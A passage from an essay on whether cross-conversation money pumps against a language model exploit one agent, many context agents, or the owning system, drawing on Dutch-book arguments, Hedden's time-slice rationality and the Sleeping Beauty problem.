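| Suspicious of every offer | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Refuses |

These predictions assume agents that never make mistakes, so a real test would need many answers to each offer. A tester can identify the agent that refuses to close loops because its answers change when the record changes. The agent with a fixed ranking gives the same answers with either record. It will pay $1 to trade C for B, even when that completes a loop, because it ranks B above C.

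## Whether the losses show one exploitable agent or many

A trade record can show how a model trades without showing whose mistake the collector's loss was. In each of the three conversations, the model made one trade and preferred the camera it got. The same question arises when a bookmaker takes money from two people who disagree.

### Two people and one bookmaker

In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen pointed out that a bookmaker can make a sure profit from any two people whose probabilities differ. Suppose Ann and Ben share a bank account. Ann thinks rain on Saturday is 50 percent likely, and Ben thinks it is 90 percent likely. A bookmaker sells Ann a ticket for 49 cents that pays $1 if Saturday is dry, and sells Ben a ticket for 89 cents that pays $1 if it rains. Each expects to gain a cent on average. Together they pay $1.38 and get back exactly $1.

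The table shows how each of them expects the account to change, in cents.

| Tickets bought | Ann's expectation | Ben's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Ann's only | +1 | −39 |
| Ben's only | −39 | +1 |
| Both | −38 | −38 |

Ann expects the account to be a cent better off if she buys her ticket, whatever Ben does, and Ben expects the same of his. So both buy, although both would prefer that neither did. If they decided together, as Rabinowicz's view of exploitation would suggest, they would refuse. Neither has broken a law of probability, and neither is selfish, since they care about the same account.

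If Ann and Ben had separate accounts, the bookmaker would still make 38 cents, but neither Ann nor Ben would be certain to lose. If it rained, Ben would gain 11 cents and Ann would lose 49. Miller (2022) argues in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* that joint finances turn the bookmaker's sure gain into a sure loss for both people.

Now suppose Ann makes both bets herself. On Thursday she gives rain a probability of 50 percent and buys the first ticket. On Friday she gives it 90 percent and buys the second. She loses the same 38 cents. Christensen concluded that if the loss doesn't show that Ann and Ben are irrational, it doesn't show that Ann alone is irrational either. She may have changed her estimate because she read a weather forecast on Friday morning.

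Miller accepts that the two cases are equivalent but draws the opposite conclusion. He compares both to the Byzantine Generals problem from computer science, in which generals must agree on a plan, but some may be traitors who, like faulty processors, send different messages to different colleagues. If there is one traitor and forged messages can't be detected, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if there are at least four generals in total. Two people who disagree, or one person at two different times, are too few to find out who is wrong. Miller thinks an ideally rational agent would avoid all such conflicts, but he doesn't hold humans to that standard.

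In the weather bets, Ann and Ben give different answers to the same question, though each of them is consistent. In the camera pump, three fresh conversations with a model may agree about everything, so that each would choose A over B, B over C and C over A if it got those offers. A vote among several copies might outvote a faulty processor, but here it would return the same loop. The collector's loss can therefore come either from conversations that disagree or from a loop that they all share.

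### One model behind every answer

The case for treating the underlying model as one agent across all its conversations is strongest when those conversations share the same preference loop. The same weights produce every answer, and retraining them could change every answer. A man with amnesia who buys the same newspaper three times in a morning is still one man, and a newsagent who noticed could keep selling him copies. Likewise, the dealer needs to learn only one set of preferences to predict the choices made in each new conversation.

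A researcher could check for a shared loop by starting three separate calls with the same text and then adding a different pair of cameras to each. The contexts are identical until the pairs appear, so a stable loop in the answers cannot come from preferences that already differed between the conversations.

Some philosophers already attribute beliefs to models in this way. As Goldstein explains, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) measure a model's degree of belief in a claim roughly by how likely it is to answer yes when asked whether the claim is true. That likelihood does not depend on the history of any particular conversation.

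Goldstein doubts that the model itself has beliefs and desires. On a common view, a system has them if they best explain its behaviour, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. He imagines an organism that picks its best option 95 percent of the time and otherwise chooses at random. Its beliefs and desires, plus some noise, explain what it does. He argues that word probabilities explain a language model's behaviour better than beliefs and desires do. But the same argument may rule out desires in people, because a complete account of a person's neurons would also predict their choices without mentioning desires, and few people would conclude that the person has none.

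He also proposes a more practical standard, by which a model that is coherent as often as people are would fit the ordinary idea of something with beliefs and desires. Wang and colleagues found lower cycle rates in more capable models, which is evidence for a model agent by this standard. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tested people.

### A new agent in every conversation

Goldstein's alternative is the context agent, which is the model within a single conversation and ends when the conversation does. If the model can read that it has already given A a 30 percent chance and B a 40 percent chance, and A and B cannot both happen, it can work out that "A or B" must have a 70 percent chance. Goldstein finds a similar idea in a 2023 paper by Shanahan and colleagues, who describe a language model as playing different characters in different contexts.

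Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also ties the agent to the conversation. He argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent", a virtual entity bound to a conversation's memory thread, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, describes such a thread as a sequence of hardware instances, each of which receives the conversation so far. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this to an online shopping cart, which a customer can use as one thing even if no single machine runs it throughout. According to the post, the philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that such a thread is a persisting conversation partner.

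If each conversation is its own agent, the collector's three trades are like trades by three strangers. The comparison works best for a model that makes its later answers fit its earlier ones. Goldstein likens such a model to a resolute chooser, who sticks to an earlier plan. Its answers in fresh contexts might form the usual loop, even though within a conversation it keeps to the ranking its first two answers imply.

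| First two answers | Third answer, to stay consistent | Ranking in that conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | A over C | A, B, C |
| B over C, C over A | B over A | B, C, A |
| C over A, A over B | C over B | C, A, B |

One model has produced three agents. Each has a sensible ranking, but their rankings differ, as Ann's and Ben's do. A dealer who trades back and forth between them can collect fees even though each agent is consistent.

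In the cross-conversation pump, each conversation consists of one offer and a one-word reply. An agent that exists for only one choice cannot contradict itself, so calling it consistent means little. Perrier and Bennett doubt that one prompt and one reply are enough to identify an agent, because nothing separates it from the model or the prompt.

Memory makes the boundary between agents harder to draw. If Tuesday's context contains a record of Monday's trades, Monday's agent may still exist, or a new agent may have read its notes. Perrier and Bennett distinguish continuity within a session from persistence across sessions, and point out that any persistence an agent gets from added text depends on whoever selects or summarises that text. *The Artificial Self* argues that the instance, the model and the persona are all coherent choices for the boundary of an AI's identity. If so, the collector's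 loss cannot show which one is correct.

### One purse

The exploited party might instead be the deployed system (the model together with its instructions and ledger) or the person who owns it. None of the philosophers named here defends this position, although Miller's remark about joint finances comes close.

A camera shop might have two clerks who work on different days and never speak. One thinks camera A sells better, and the other thinks camera B does. On Monday the first clerk gives a dealer a B and $1 for an A. On Tuesday the second clerk gives the same dealer an A and $1 for a B. The shop now has the same stock as before and $2 less. The shop's owner is clearly the one who is poorer and who could prevent the loss, whether or not the clerks together count as one mind.

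The owner may still have behaved sensibly. If a shared stock system costs $20 a month and the losses to the dealer come to $5 a month, it is cheaper to accept the losses. A collector could reasonably decline a memory feature for the same reason.

The shared purse explains why joint and separate accounts gave such different results for Ann and Ben, but not what caused the loss. If the collector hired two models from rival companies and a dealer exploited their different tastes, the collector would still lose money, even if neither model had cyclic preferences. A joint account also doesn't make a married couple one agent. A firm has a better claim to be one because, as Perrier and Bennett note, stable institutional practices such as the law give corporations an identity.

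### Whether earlier and later selves have to agree

Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that rationality makes no special demand for a person's earlier and later selves to agree. He starts with Fickle Frank, a physicist who favours one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunchtime, without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while a conference of physicists with the same range of views does not. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists have different evidence, whereas Frank's evidence never changed. Many people would instead say that Frank has to agree with himself.

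Hedden holds that what someone ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what they believed at other times, and that they should treat evidence about their own past or future beliefs like evidence about anyone else's. He supports this with a case that resembles copying a model into two conversations. A machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and builds exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one duplicate, both or neither. Hedden argues that we can know what each duplicate should believe without settling this, because the evidence each one has is enough.

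Hedden treats bets made over time as a Prisoner's Dilemma between a person's selves. The table for Ann and Ben also fits Ann on Thursday and Ann on Friday. Each self expects to do better by buying, whatever the other does, so both buy and end up with a result they dislike. Hedden sees nothing irrational in this, just as two separate people can reach such a result without being irrational.

Hedden's theory can still fault a model for contradicting itself across conversations, because it requires people with the same evidence to have the same beliefs. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, every session about a given stock had the same evidence. When the answers could not all be right together, at least one session had the wrong probability by Hedden's standard, even if each session was a separate agent, and the bettor's profit was a symptom of that mistake.

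The camera pump is less clear because each request describes only two of the three cameras, so the evidence differs slightly between conversations. Lenman (2017) reports in *Reasons without Humans* that Hedden, in his later book, also claims that only one set of ultimate preferences is rational for any body of evidence. Lenman finds the argument for this far too quick. Without that claim, preferences among the cameras could reasonably differ across the three conversations.

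Lenman objects more generally that Hedden removes most of what people mean by rationality. Hedden treats stable intentions, like a good memory, as useful but not required by reason. Lenman describes a Russian nobleman who gives generously to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative causes in old age, so that the gifts cancel out and he might as well have kept his money. He also imagines a Professor Lucky, who forms every belief and makes every decision at random and happens to be right each time. She meets Hedden's standard at every moment, but Lenman denies that she is rational in any meaningful sense. For the same reason, a model that refused the third trade because of a coin toss would deserve no credit for it.

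Lenman adds that practical aims usually extend over time. This point applies better to the collector, who wants a good camera and some money left at the end of the year, than to a conversation that ends after one word.

A review of Hedden's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews tests Hedden's theory on Capricious Carrie, a student who wants a degree but keeps changing her mind about what to study. On any given day her choice of subject fits her wish to graduate, so the theory has trouble explaining why she seems irrational. The reviewer is not sure she is irrational, and thinks she may just be indecisive.

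Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, defends standards that apply over time to processes such as reasoning, rather than to any series of beliefs. He compares Hedden's argument to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. An arrow moves even though it does not move at any single instant. Similarly, people can disobey the order "Don't move!", though not at a single instant. Even if the evidence at each moment determines what someone should believe then, their reasoning over a minute can still be good or bad.

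Podgorski holds that such standards apply only if one mental state causes the next in the right way. Someone whose beliefs change because lightning keeps striking their head has not reasoned from one belief to another, even if the beliefs follow a sensible order. He can therefore explain why a person's earlier and later selves are connected in a way that strangers are not, without first settling questions of personal identity.

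His view seems to support treating stateless calls as separate agents. In a long conversation, earlier answers and reasons help produce later ones. Across fresh contexts, the first acceptance affects the second conversation only by changing one line of text from "you have camera B and $100" to "you have camera A and $99". This links the two conversations causally, but hardly makes them one train of thought. A person who paid the dealer three times could be guilty of bad reasoning over time, but the three calls would not be. A trade record would restore some of the connection, and a full transcript more.

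### Losing money by forgetting

People forget things all the time, and forgetting changes the probabilities they assign. Bradley asks why no industry profits from this the way casinos profit from people's love of risk (*How to lose your memory without losing your money*, 2024).

Suppose Ann sees a forecast on Thursday and gives rain a probability of 90 percent. By Friday she has forgotten the forecast and is back at 50 percent. A bookmaker who sells her the rain ticket on Thursday and the dry ticket on Friday makes 38 cents. But if Ann knows on Friday that the second ticket would complete a losing pair, she can work out that her first bet was on rain and that she must have had a reason for it. She then trusts her better-informed earlier self, raises her probability of rain and refuses the ticket.

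Bradley calls a series of losing bets an "explicit Dutch strategy" if, each time the agent bets, it knows the stakes and odds of every bet in the series and knows that together they form such a series. He considers these strategies the clearest signs of irrationality, and forgetful people can avoid them by deferring to their earlier selves. A bookmaker who forgot as much as Ann would not know which ticket to offer her on Friday.

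By Bradley's standard, the cross-conversation pump is not explicit, because the model has no information about the other trades. His solution for forgetful people is to trust a better-informed self, but this doesn't help the model much, because it had no information about the cameras on Monday that it lacks on Wednesday. If the model has information that a trade would complete a losing loop and still accepts it, its lack of memory no longer excuses the trade.

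The Sleeping Beauty problem separates forgetting from the other causes of a sure loss. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. "Halfers" think she should then give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" say 1/3.

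Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. On Sunday the bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, he offers another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. He adds a few cents to each bet to make it attractive. She loses $15 and wins $10 if the coin lands heads, and wins $15 and loses $10 twice if it lands tails, so either way she ends up about $5 poorer. The bookmaker can sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, so unlike the camera dealer he needs no information that she lacks.

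A halfer who follows causal decision theory considers only what her present choice causes. She will accept the bet on waking, because it looks like an even chance of winning or losing $10. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory also takes into account that her situation is exactly the same on both days, so if she accepts now, she almost certainly accepts on the other day too. Tails would then cost her $20, so she refuses. Briggs showed in 2010 that thirders face the reverse problem.

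| Probability of heads on waking | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Sure loss | Safe |
| 1/3 | Safe | Sure loss |

The thirder's sure loss comes from different bets. On Sunday she accepts one that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On each waking she accepts one that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She again ends up $5 poorer.

All four versions of Beauty forget the same things, but two of them lose nothing, so forgetting does not make a sure loss inevitable. Similarly, an agent with no memory is safe from the camera dealer if it has a fixed ranking. The two versions that lose use a decision rule that doesn't fit their probabilities.

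Those results may not extend to every version of the problem. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a variant in which evidential decision theorists lose whether they are halfers or thirders. In a 2023 talk at the University of Oxford's *DPhil Seminar*, the speaker presented a variant in which both decision theories allow Beauty to accept a Dutch book, and argued that accepting it is entirely rational. Sleeping Beauty also makes it harder to infer beliefs from bets. As *Bayesian Beauty* explains, many philosophers think that halfers should not bet at odds that match their probabilities.

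Copies of a language model are in much the same position as Sleeping Beauty on her two wakings. If they get the same text at temperature 0, they nearly always give the same answer. Armstrong (2011) proposes a decision theory in which agents treat their decisions as linked in such cases. He recommends it for the gains it allows and does not claim it is ideal. A model that followed this theory would consider what happens if every similar conversation ends in the same choice.

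That would be enough to refuse Hitchcock's second bet, but the camera pump is harder to refuse. Its three requests involve different pairs of cameras, so the model would have to link its answer about A and B to its answers about the other two pairs. It would also have to suspect that the other offers were coming. Conitzer's argument depends on a similar link between situations that are different but "symmetric".

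### Four tests for three kinds of agent

Much of the disagreement is about whether the conversations draw on the same money, whether they serve the same aims, whether someone controls them all, and whether that person can set a policy in advance. The table applies these four tests to three common uses of a model.

| Test | Chatbot serving strangers | Shopping agent for one user | Many copies working for one firm |
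|---|---|---|---|
| One purse | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shared aims | The same facts, but different tastes | Yes, unless the user's tastes change | Mostly, though branches may differ |
| Common control | The developer | The user and the developer | The firm and the developer |
| Policy fixed in advance | Possible for facts, unsuitable for tastes | Possible | Possible, with a shared ledger too |

A chatbot may recommend camera A to a portrait photographer and camera B to a mountaineer. A dealer who trades with both makes money because they want different things, and each is happy with the trade. Here it makes sense to treat the conversations as separate agents, and a single ranking for everybody would make the advice worse.

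Strangers who give a chatbot the same information should get the same forecast. If it tells one user that tomorrow has a 60 percent chance of rain and another that tomorrow has a 60 percent chance of staying dry, at least one forecast must be wrong. Neither user is certain to lose money by acting on the forecast, but the conflict is still a fault in the model, and only the developer can correct it at the source.

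The shopping agent passes all four tests. It makes no practical difference whether the collector has hired one agent or a series of short-lived ones, because the collector pays for every trade and can put a ranking or a trade record into every conversation. The one exception is when the collector's preferences change. If the collector wants a light camera for a summer trip and the old one back in autumn, the agent may complete the whole loop of trades and still serve the collector well. The loop is then not a money pump, because the fees pay for trades the collector wanted.

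A firm with many copies has the same options, but its copies may trade at the same moment. Suppose a camera chain has all three cameras in stock. In the same minute, one copy swaps a B for an A, another swaps an A for a C, and a third swaps a C for a B, each paying $1. The chain ends up with the same stock and $3 less. No copy could have found the other trades in a record, because they had not happened yet. A fixed ranking would have prevented the loss, and so would a central program that approved trades one at a time. Miller's comparison with faulty processors suggests this kind of trusted checker.

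These cases suggest that the four tests are useful for different questions. Shared aims determine whether going round the loop is a loss, and the purse determines who bears it. Common control and the ability to fix a policy matter more for responsibility. Ann and Ben have to persuade each other, whereas a firm can rewrite the instructions that all its copies read. If the firm knows about the dealer and does nothing, it is partly at fault, however many agents the copies amount to.

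### Which agent is coherent

A claim that a model is coherent can refer to the model agent, the context agent or the whole system, and each needs different evidence. The model agent's answers must be consistent across separate conversations, while the context agent's answers only need to be consistent within each conversation. A system can be safe from exploitation even if its model fails both tests, because a program can block the losing trades.

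GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts conflicted slightly between separate sessions, so the model agent is slightly incoherent, but each context agent that got all 14 questions at once was very nearly coherent. A trading system that used the conflicting forecasts would still be safe on those questions if its margin were large enough.
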